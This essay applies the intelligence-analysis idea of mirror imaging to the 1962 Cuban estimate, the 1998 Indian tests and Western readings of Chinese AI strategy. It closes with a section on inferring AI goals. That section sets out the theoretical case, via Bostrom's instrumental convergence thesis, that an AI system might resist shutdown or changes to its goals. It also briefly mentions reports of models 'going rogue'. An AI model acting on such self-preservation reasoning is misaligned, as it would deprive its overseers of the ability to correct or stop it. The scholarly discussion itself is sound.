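# Mirror Imaging in the Analysis of Chinese AI Strategy and of AI Systems' Goals

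## What is mirror imaging, and did it cause the 1962 Cuban missile misjudgment?

Mirror imaging means filling gaps in one's knowledge of another actor by assuming that it thinks and chooses as one would. The term comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts often have to predict the decisions of governments whose deliberations they cannot observe. A much-studied example is American intelligence's failure to foresee that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Critics now say the same error affects American assessments of China's AI laboratories and regulators. Anyone trying to work out an AI system's goals faces a version of the same problem.

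*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes mirror imaging as a mistake made by analysts who do not know what the other side will do and assume it will do what the United States would do in its place. Richards Heuer wrote most of the book between 1978 and 1986 as internal articles for CIA analysts, and the agency later published the collection (CIA, 1999). He treats a sentence that opens "if I were running the Indian Government" as a sign of mirror imaging. He accepts that an analyst with no insight into the other side's thinking may have nothing else to go on, but says the analyst should put little confidence in the result.

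Heuer's example of mirror imaging is South Africa. In 1977, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site there. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought Pretoria had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. They were judging South Africa's interests from an American perspective, when they needed to consider how South Africa's government saw them. Heuer's general explanation, that people in other cultures do not think as Americans do, is too loose. Applied without evidence, it can lead to the opposite error, essentialism, which explains behaviour by a group's supposed fixed nature. Elsewhere in the book, Heuer argues more carefully that to see a foreign leader's options as the leader sees them, an analyst must know the leader's values, assumptions and misunderstandings.

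Mirror imaging is easy to confuse with the rational actor model, which predicts a choice by working out which option best serves the actor's presumed goals. Suppose a leader is considering a gamble that brings a gain G if his opponent accepts it and a loss L if the opponent resists. Let p be the leader's own estimate of the chance of acceptance. A leader who maximises expected value gambles when pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(G + L). If the loss would be four times the gain, he needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the opponent will accept. A leader who is 90 per cent sure therefore goes ahead, and an observer who is certain the opponent will resist thinks he is irrational.

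To use the model, an analyst has to estimate G, L and p for someone else. One way to get them wrong is mirror imaging, in which the analyst substitutes their own values or beliefs about the odds. But even an analyst who understands a leader's aims very well will fail if the leader never weighs the options, or if a faction forces the decision on him. Mirror imaging can also occur where no calculation is involved, as when someone projects a habit by expecting foreign politicians to forget their campaign promises because politicians at home do.

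### The estimate of 19 September 1962

In the first half of 1962, Cuba received about two shiploads of Soviet arms a month. Between late July and the second half of October, ships carrying military cargo made 125 voyages to the island, according to Heitchue's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022). On 19 September, during this build-up, the US intelligence agencies approved SNIE 85-3-62, a Special National Intelligence Estimate, which is a formal joint judgement on an urgent question. Its drafters worked under Sherman Kent, a former Yale historian who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates. An excerpt survives as the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962).

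The estimate judged that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political advantage, and so had sent the weapons to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. It added that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke American intervention and so defeat that purpose. Much of the reasoning depended on this inference about Soviet thinking. The arms that had arrived, mostly for air and coastal defence, fitted the defensive reading. The estimate said Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles, depending heavily on whether it expected to get away with it.

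The drafters next considered the right answer, medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles. They granted that these would bring the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage", as would a submarine base, which they thought more likely. They rejected both as "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it, because either would mean taking far greater risks with the United States than Moscow had taken before. In a January estimate on the Caribbean, excerpted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject, the agencies had already judged that the value of such bases to Moscow would probably not outweigh the risks.

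*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), an article in the CIA's own journal, draws on the historian John Lewis Gaddis to reconstruct the reasoning of Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba, as the drafters supposed. But he thought that once the missiles were operational, Washington would not dare to act even if it found them, so his plan depended on keeping them secret until then. On this account, the drafters correctly identified his goal of defending Cuba but failed to see that he would use the missiles to achieve it.

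Scholars of the crisis disagree about the rest of Khrushchev's thinking. Kenneth Absher, one of two Latin America analysts in Kent's office, helped draft the estimate. In *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009), he argues that Khrushchev thought President Kennedy weak, partly because of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion by CIA-trained exiles in 1961, and expected him to accept the missiles as a fait accompli. Smith, following Gaddis, says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and treated the strategic value of the missiles as secondary. On both accounts, Khrushchev put p, the chance of American acquiescence, much higher than Kent's staff did, and this was the widest gap between their views.

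### Kent's defence and Smith's reply

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, a classified article answering his critics, Kent (1964) admits that his office "came down on the wrong side" but argues that it could hardly have done otherwise. The CIA's Inspector General had reviewed more than a thousand reports from human observers and found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of the eight deserved real attention, but none had reached his office before it finished the estimate.

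Lacking direct evidence, his staff reviewed how cautiously Moscow had behaved in earlier crises. They also noted that Americans were angry about a communist government in Cuba, and judged that "the Soviets must be aware of these American attitudes". They concluded from the record of Soviet foreign policy that Moscow would not take so large a risk, especially in Cuba.

Some critics said that Kent's staff should have tried looking at the world through Soviet eyes. This greatly annoyed Kent, who wrote that doing so was the first rule of the trade and compared such critics to people who tell pastry cooks about the usefulness of flour. He had even less patience with attempts to role-play Soviet leaders. One intelligence service had staffed a mock Kremlin with its own officers and some former communists, who soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

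Kent thought prediction works when the foreign leader is sane, has to consult others, knows his country's interests and traditions, and is well informed. By his account, the last condition failed in 1962 because Moscow misread the American mood. His staff missed the decision, he wrote, "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". (Smith and Heitchue both quote him as saying "such a mistake", which is a smaller admission.) He claimed some validation afterward because Washington had reacted just as his staff thought it would. This is an odd claim, since their job was to predict what the Soviet Union would do, including its errors.

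Smith accepts that Kent knew analysts should see a situation through the adversary's eyes, but argues that the Soviet decision maker his staff imagined was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" with a sound grasp of American public opinion and the pressures on American politicians. Smith finds no indication in Kent's article that anyone challenged the assumption that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Castro. He concludes that knowing about mirror imaging did not prevent Kent's staff from doing it.

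Smith treats Kent's sentence about Khrushchev's mistake as a case of the rational actor fallacy and calls mirror imaging a related pitfall. The CIA's school for analysts, which is named after Kent, had combined the two into a single item in a 2005 list of common errors. But the estimate's conclusions do not contain mirror imaging in Heuer's strict sense, which would mean reasoning that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba because Washington would not do such a thing. Washington had in fact done something similar, with Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, so Kent's staff might have come closer to the truth if they had asked what the United States would do in Moscow's position.

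They projected their own knowledge onto Moscow. As Americans, they knew how Americans would take the news, and they assumed the Soviets knew too. This counts as mirror imaging in the broad sense, because they filled a gap in what they knew about Soviet beliefs with beliefs of their own. Smith suggests that checking this assumption might have prompted Washington to tell the Soviets plainly how strongly it felt, though he calls the likely effect on predictions about Khrushchev debatable. Absher's account gives little reason to think a plain message would have helped. According to Absher, Kennedy activated military reserves and issued strongly worded warnings, and Khrushchev still thought he was weak.

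### How much the label explains

The drafters gave precedent as their reason for dismissing the missiles. They were right that Moscow had never placed such weapons outside the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, as Absher says, but he blames a "status quo mind-set". Heuer treats this habit separately from mirror imaging, as reasoning by comparison, in which the analyst assumes that the unknown parts of the present resemble the known parts of the past. Kent may have been prone to it. The introduction to his collected essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), describes him as having a historian's eye and tending to see crises as "blips" in longer continuities.

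Still, precedent alone could not have supported the conclusion. A record of Soviet caution was evidence against a missile deployment only if Soviet leaders saw the deployment as reckless, which depended on what they believed about the Americans. The argument from precedent therefore also relied on the untested assumption.

Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little evidence, so they relied more heavily on that assumption. Heitchue describes the precautions taken in Operation Anadyr, Moscow's name for the deployment. The planners sent nothing about it by radio or cable, even in code, and a few senior officials carried the papers by hand. Some units took winter clothing to make the operation look like an exercise in the far north. Smith, however, finds no suggestion in Kent's article that deception misdirected the analysis. Heitchue and Smith can both be right, because concealment explains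 why the analysts had no good reports of missiles but not why they drew the conclusion they did from that lack of reports.

Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, shows that Washington had also limited its own surveillance. On 10 September, senior officials worried about losing a U-2 spy plane to Cuba's new air defences cut back flights over the interior of the island for five weeks. But a U-2 could not have photographed recognisable missile equipment around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, before it arrived there on 17 or 18 September. The gap in coverage therefore helps explain why the mistake lasted until the flight of 14 October, but it can hardly explain the estimate itself, which the agencies approved on 19 September. Holland thinks the estimate made the restrictions harder to reverse.

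One senior official, Director of Central Intelligence John McCone, did expect the missiles. He raised the possibility on 10 August and kept raising it by cable from his honeymoon in France. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these cables, after a U-2 found surface-to-air missile sites on 29 August, McCone reasoned that such an expensive defence made sense only if it was there to hide something, such as ballistic missiles. Kent's board replied that other explanations were more reasonable. This was a fair objection, because Moscow had sent the same air-defence missiles to other client states. The sites were therefore not strongly diagnostic, since diagnostic evidence is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

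On 16 September, McCone described how the Soviets might get a missile unit ready within hours of pouring a concrete pad, based on the American Thors and Jupiters he had seen in Britain and Italy. His cable appears under the title State Department's *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), although he was the sender. The dissenter who turned out to be right was therefore reasoning in part from American practice. On 20 September, after receiving the estimate's conclusions, he wrote that a base in Cuba would give Moscow so strong a "trading position" on every other dispute that it might take risks nobody expected. In the terms used above, a large enough G makes a gamble worth taking at a lower p.

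A CIA veteran interviewed by WGBH recalled that McCone "just guessed", and Heitchue says McCone had no evidence for his belief. McCone had also told colleagues in August that Khrushchev wanted to make up a Soviet lag in nuclear missiles. If Gaddis is right, McCone mistook a secondary motive for the main one. James Blight and David Welch, whom Smith quotes, think his dissent "holds no interesting general lesson" for intelligence work. That seems too harsh, because McCone's cable of 20 September focused on the weakest step in the estimate, and he needed no secret source to write it.

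Some insiders deny that there was an analytic failure. Russell Jack Smith, later the head of the CIA's analytical directorate, sided with Kent. Holland reports that Kent remarked afterwards that the government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union would also have opposed McCone. In September and early October, while the missiles were going in, Khrushchev himself changed his mind about how the United States would probably respond, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964). The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* makes the fair point that critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done.

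These points support a limited defence of the judgment that missiles were unlikely. One occurrence does not refute such a judgment, and "unlikely" may have been the right word on 19 September. But the drafters were still wrong to present as evident a premise that nobody had checked. If they had written that missiles were unlikely provided Moscow understood the American mood, readers would have seen the assumption on which the judgment depended. Mirror imaging is a reasonable name for the error in that premise, but it leaves out too much to be a name for the whole misjudgment.

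### India, 1998

The term "mirror imaging" better fits a later failure, when American intelligence gave no warning of India's nuclear tests in May 1998. The tests came within two months of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, taking office. "We did not get it right. Period," said the CIA's director in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 1998). Tenet had asked Admiral David Jeremiah to find out why there was no warning, and the CIA released Jeremiah's remarks to reporters on 2 June (CIA, 1998).

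Jeremiah's "bottom line" was that both intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed "that the BJP would behave as we behave". His first example was that Americans expected the party's election platform to work like a Western one, full of promises that politicians drop when governing proves difficult. But the BJP was "dead serious". Its previous government had lasted only 13 days, and now that it led a 14-party coalition, it meant to move fast. His second example concerned values. Officials asked why anyone would give up economic advantages to conduct a test, but not how much India's leaders might value the country's security needs and national pride. Heuer took the phrase "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set" from this inquiry.

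The Cuban case differs in the evidence available to the Americans. Moscow hid its plan from Kent's staff, and its public statement of 11 September 1962, which the estimate cites, did not reveal it. The BJP had published its aims, but US officials discounted them by analogy with American politicians they knew, which is mirror imaging in Heuer's strict sense.

But Jeremiah did not blame mirror imaging alone. Few people in India knew of the tests in advance, and Indian officials were saying in public that there would be none. American officials had confronted the government over test preparations in 1995 and 1996. Jeremiah believed this had probably averted a test, but it had also shown India some of what US intelligence looked for, and so what to hide. Only one American analyst regularly covered the problem. Asked how far the episode was an intelligence failure and how far an Indian success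 at keeping a secret, Jeremiah answered, "About equal." He called for more contrary thinking among analysts. He expected some at the CIA to reply that they had already done this, but said that if so, they had still reached the same answer as they had for the past decade.

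## Do American assumptions distort the reading of Chinese AI labs and regulators?

At a panel on US–China competition in AI in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology asked from the audience why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations between the two countries. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and had heard the leading American labs' predictions for the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". According to *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), the panel largely left the question unanswered.

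Krejsa's opening words are almost exactly the ones Heuer gave as a sign of mirror imaging. But Krejsa was asking why Xi was not behaving like a man who found the American lead intolerable, rather than defending a forecast. Perhaps Xi does not believe what the labs say. In that case Krejsa had assumed that Xi shared Silicon Valley's beliefs about AI, much as Kent's staff assumed that Moscow knew the American mood as an American would. But Xi might instead believe the labs and lack the chips to compete, or he might be competing in ways that Americans do not recognise.

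In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America cannot slow down AI development unless China does, and that China will not. Many of the people who have defended America's AI strategy to him on such grounds first admitted that they were not China experts.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, within years. American officials often assume that Beijing expects it too and is racing to build it first. Early in 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk examined this assumption in a staged debate between a Believer and a Skeptic.

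The Believer pointed to Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who had said his company's goal was AGI, and to the Bank of China, which had promised AI firms 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic replied that this came to $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, while the plan for the American data-centre project Stargate was to spend $100 billion a year. In a funding round that listed AGI as a focus, China's industry ministry had asked for data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips and had put AGI in the same category as the metaverse. By one estimate China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but their owners had scattered them across small clusters. The Skeptic concluded that China lacked belief in AGI. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that the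 question treats China as a single actor.

An observer who takes a lack of enormous clusters as a lack of ambition assumes that anyone who wanted AGI would pursue it as American labs do, by building such clusters.

Some of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean AGI or, more modestly, general-purpose AI. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for its development in spring 2023, many readers abroad saw the term translated as "AGI". A couple of months later, an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* cited the meeting and contrasted the term with specialised AI. It described systems that can do many kinds of task and did not mention outthinking humans.

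Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that it was safe in 2017 to read 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI, but that it no longer is. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, proposes to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, and in the next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型). If both terms meant general-purpose AI, the drafters would have had little reason to use them side by side. This is a good argument, though "explore" is a weak verb and the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will transform the world.

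She also finds that many Chinese scientists mean something different by AGI. In American labs the leading theory is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The work is mostly coding, so it could go very fast. The Chinese version usually involves a body. A model learns from images and other data as well as text, and builds a "world model" that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot then takes the action, and the model trains on the result. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the lab Z.ai, describes such a loop, and Alibaba's chief executive makes a similar case. Qian thinks this loop will take far longer to close than the American one. It also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the belief in this approach developed alongside those constraints. Chinese labs do not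 all share this view, however. DeepSeek shows little interest in robots, and Z.ai itself treats coding agents as central.

Other analysts think Beijing wants AGI much more than this. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the Party treats frontier research and wide deployment as two halves of one policy, so evidence of deployment is not evidence against frontier research. He thinks that calling Chinese policy merely pragmatic misunderstands how the state organises technology. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring other approaches to AGI, including embodied ones, alongside large models. Analysts who watch only the large models will miss this work.

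Each camp is in effect accusing the other of projection. People who doubt that there is a race say Americans have projected their own ambition onto Beijing. Johnson and the CSET authors imply that the doubters expect Beijing to pursue that ambition by an American method, and conclude from the absence of that method that Beijing lacks the ambition.

The official record does little to settle this question, as the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI shows. Rinehart emphasises the call for an "application-oriented approach" in the state broadcaster's headline, and concludes that China is pursuing adoption over AGI. Johnson emphasises Xi's call to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, and concludes that Xi had tacitly endorsed AGI. Qian notes that Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, thinks AGI requires a machine that can operate in physical surroundings and among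 people, not only process data. The official summary would probably have looked much the same whether or not Xi wanted AGI.

Johnson sometimes reads documents too favorably to his thesis. He cites a June 2025 ministry meeting about 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the term describes the large models that companies already sell. He also says that early policy avoided the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), even though a 2017 plan he had just quoted contains it. However, the Five-Year Plan that came out five months after he published in October 2025 brought official wording closer to his thesis.

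Qian's most useful warning is that Chinese labs may work on recursive self-improvement without saying so. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed records of its own work back into training, and said it had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, but Qian doubts that they were hiding anything, since automating software work is useful whatever one thinks about AGI. Chinese labs have since become more willing to use the phrase. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements from late November, reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist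 calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

On this evidence, several Chinese labs are seeking AGI, and the central government has adopted it as a distant aim, one of many. Nobody has produced good evidence that the government is rushing to build it on an American timetable.

### Do Chinese firms and the state act as one?

Yang Zhilin, who runs the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, has called AGI the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. But Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports that a panel including Moonshot's president broadly agreed that China sees AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy and is not running a race centred on AGI. These statements conflict only if a company must have the same goals as its country. Johnson comes close to assuming this when he treats a remark about superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign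 of what the Party-state believes.

The assumption matters a great deal in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the American lab published on 14 May. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". It argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The Party already uses AI for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and its army buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's. On Anthropic's account, Chinese labs stay close to the frontier by smuggling American chips, renting them abroad, and using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them (distillation). If Washington closes these routes, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it does not, China could have near-frontier models by 2028 and deploy them faster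 than its rivals.

Anthropic describes a competition broader than a dash for AGI. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it counts adoption, global distribution and political stability as fronts alongside model intelligence. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts. The company competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, but that does not make its argument wrong.

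Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, issue 360 of his newsletter ChinAI. He compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded. Three concern how Chinese institutions behave.

Ding denies that China would win on adoption if its models matched America's. Across all businesses, he says, China's rate of cloud computing adoption is half America's, even though China has giant cloud companies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he also cites regulatory obstacles as a reason for slow adoption. He somewhat overstates Anthropic's position, since the company presents faster Chinese adoption as one conditional scenario. Still, that scenario depends on the Party being able to turn a slogan into working software in millions of firms. Believing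 that it can is closer to essentialism than to mirror imaging. The belief attributes efficiency to a state because it is authoritarian, and few Americans think their own government could do the same.

Mirror imaging better describes the idea that the world will choose between a complete American set of chips, models and services and a complete Chinese one. The Trump administration wants to export an American "stack", and Americans can easily imagine Beijing doing the same with a Chinese one. Ding answers that American and Chinese layers are already mixed. The American start-up Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and before that a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship. Anthropic's own evidence supports him, because the Chinese labs it complains about are training on American chips.

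Ding is less certain about Party access. Anthropic says the Party would have had first use of a model like its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together, if a Chinese lab had built one first. Ding grants this "some validity" because Chinese rules require certain companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, but he objects that the rules are unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw must be. That is a fair point about the law, but the state has other means of influence, and a firm with its own aims can still be unable to refuse the Party. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's prospective investors and that some of its staff have surrendered their passports.

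Two more of Ding's objections are about the pace of AI, and one has held up better than the other. He mocked the idea that transformative AI would arrive by 2028, saying that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". This has aged badly. AI has advanced very quickly since May. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) recounts that by September, after months of news about models "going rogue", the heads of the leading American labs were calling for a slowdown.

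Ding's doubts about rapid diffusion have held up better. Anthropic expects armies to field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", but Ding found that electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Having a better model does not by itself change how an army is organised. Ding concedes, however, that recursive self-improvement could make AI unlike earlier technologies, and those technologies are a weaker guide if AI can do much of the adapting itself. His evidence about current AI is also thin, since it comes from a team of three OpenAI engineers who for a time spent their Fridays cleaning up after their coding agents.

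His remaining objections, about distillation and about whether close competition makes labs careless, have little to do with how anyone in China thinks.

Ding does not use the phrase "mirror imaging" in ChinAI #360. Neither he nor the Carnegie Endowment's China analysts, including those at Carnegie China, appear to have used it elsewhere in writing about AI. Qian comes closest when she warns against viewing Chinese AI through "a Silicon Valley lens". Calling these writers critics of mirror imaging therefore applies a term from intelligence analysis to arguments they make in other words.

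### Who makes the rules, and does anyone mean them?

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who direct the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*, have done much to complicate two common foreign views of Chinese AI regulation, that it is a decree from Xi or that it is a show for foreigners. Sheehan's earlier work traced China's AI rules to sources such as face-swap apps, investigative journalism and the ideas that companies promote. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* borrows Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the scholars and commentators who shape policy before officials write it.

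Their best example is the regulation of generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published a draft that required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no company could have done. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, adopted many of the suggestions. The economic planning commission signed it second, after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures indicates influence.

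Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a longer cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen the rules to help growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. From 2020, with Chinese firms leading the world in facial recognition and the economy rebounding, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms. Then ChatGPT appeared, growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and the regulators relented. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on three completed periods that Singer and Sheehan marked out in hindsight. They acknowledge that it also gives no clear prediction for the years since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, because the technology looks strong while the economy looks weak.

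The claim that Chinese concern about AI safety is pretence is weakest for the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), regulators, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, worked on it together. The framework warns that terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and that people could lose control of advanced systems, for which it suggests "circuit breakers". It is not binding, but the previous version led to technical standards within months. The drafters also launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event, when they could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer infer that its main audience is domestic, which makes it more likely to be sincere.

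They judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice, and Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The influence of outside experts may also have peaked. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that has grown more cautious, and academic debates that seem to have limited effect on policy.

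*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) reported that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI brought a risk of "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but warns against reading too much into it. "Control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and it is not clear that Xi shares Western safety researchers' worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. An American who assumes that Xi does may be making the same mistake as one who sees AGI in every use of 通用人工智能. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still expects the speech to have practical results, probably more testing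 before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further on 16 November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some may take it as the journal's own view. Three days later Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds few details. Meanwhile, deployment has continued. *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026) reports that in late November three agencies, including the CAC and the planning commission, issued a plan to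 rebuild the country's telecommunications networks around AI.

Chinese observers misread the United States in similar ways. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and the Speaker of the House rejected any moratorium, the state-run *Global Times* cited experts who said the two men did not really disagree. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) treats both positions as part of one effort to contain China. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's essay asked for tighter chip controls on China. But it mistakes a disagreement among Americans for a co-ordinated plan, and Americans make a similar mistake when they treat every Chinese lab as an arm of the Party. Sheehan and Zhuang found a wider range of opinion outside official media, where many people doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown impractical, as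 many Americans did. Others in China expect the American effort to fail by itself. Di, for example, predicts in *China’s AI Strategy* that America's "AI bubble" will burst, though the essay's translators suspect that China may have a bubble of its own.

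## Do people make the same error when they infer what AI systems want?

When Kent's staff misjudged Khrushchev, they were at least reasoning about another human being. They knew from their own lives how fear and pride can affect a decision, but they did not know what he believed. People who ask what an AI system wants cannot assume even that shared experience. The system did not evolve and has no body to protect, and "want" may be the wrong word for whatever produces its behaviour. Yet developers train language models to predict human writing, so the models learn a great deal about how people reason and make excuses. A model's language may therefore seem more familiar than any foreign official's, even though the way it works may be stranger.

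Writers on AI usually call the mistake anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human. It is analogous to mirror imaging because in both cases people fill a gap in their knowledge by assuming the other is like them. But an analyst who mirror-images gets the other side's beliefs or values wrong, whereas someone who anthropomorphises an AI system may be wrong that it has beliefs and values at all.

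### Anthropomorphic bias and Bostrom's two theses

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attributed the mistake to evolution. Every powerful mind our ancestors met was human, and human brains share the same complex machinery, so imagining oneself in another person's place was a good way to predict what that person would do. People now do this without noticing, even with things that are nothing like them.

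His example is the pulp-magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman that any creature would see, and probably never reasoned that insects find women attractive. Kent's staff similarly treated American anger over Cuba as a plain fact that Moscow must have noticed.

Yudkowsky also cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said God could attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being who did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. This group made the same mistake, but to a lesser degree. The experiment dealt with attention and location, so it supports a claim about motives only indirectly.

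He then makes the stronger claim that the size of the space of possible minds rules out anthropomorphism as a way of reasoning. In his view, humans occupy a tiny corner of that space, and one AI design might differ more from another than a person does from a petunia. The size of the space does mean that we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it is intelligent. But developers do not pick minds from the space at random, and we can infer little from its size about which part of it a particular kind of training will reach.

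Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument more precise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a final goal as something an agent pursues for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making paperclips. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system will come to share human values. But the thesis covers only which goals are possible, not how likely each one is.

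The instrumental convergence thesis makes up for some of that. It holds that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, because achieving those aims makes them more likely to achieve their final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is one such aim, because an agent that still exists next year can usually do more for its goal than one that does not. Another is keeping its final goal unchanged, since an agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now.

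This is the rational actor model without any assumption about what the actor values. An observer who doesn't know an agent's ultimate goals can still predict that it will probably resist being switched off. The prediction has the model's usual weakness, because it holds only for something that really does choose its actions to serve a goal.

### Are the pessimists projecting?

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, sees this error in stories of AI catastrophe. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that megalomaniacs exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and that intelligence does not require their ambitions. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same point with elephants, whose females live in co-operative groups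 without clear hierarchies. If humans had descended from elephants, people might associate intelligence with co-operation rather than dominance.

This is a good objection to anyone who infers a will to dominate from intelligence alone. But Pinker also says that goals are separate from intelligence, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The instrumental convergence thesis does not depend on a lust for power either, and Bostrom dislikes even the word "drive" for convergent aims. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them. An AI system could likewise resist shutdown because being shut down would interfere with its other goals.

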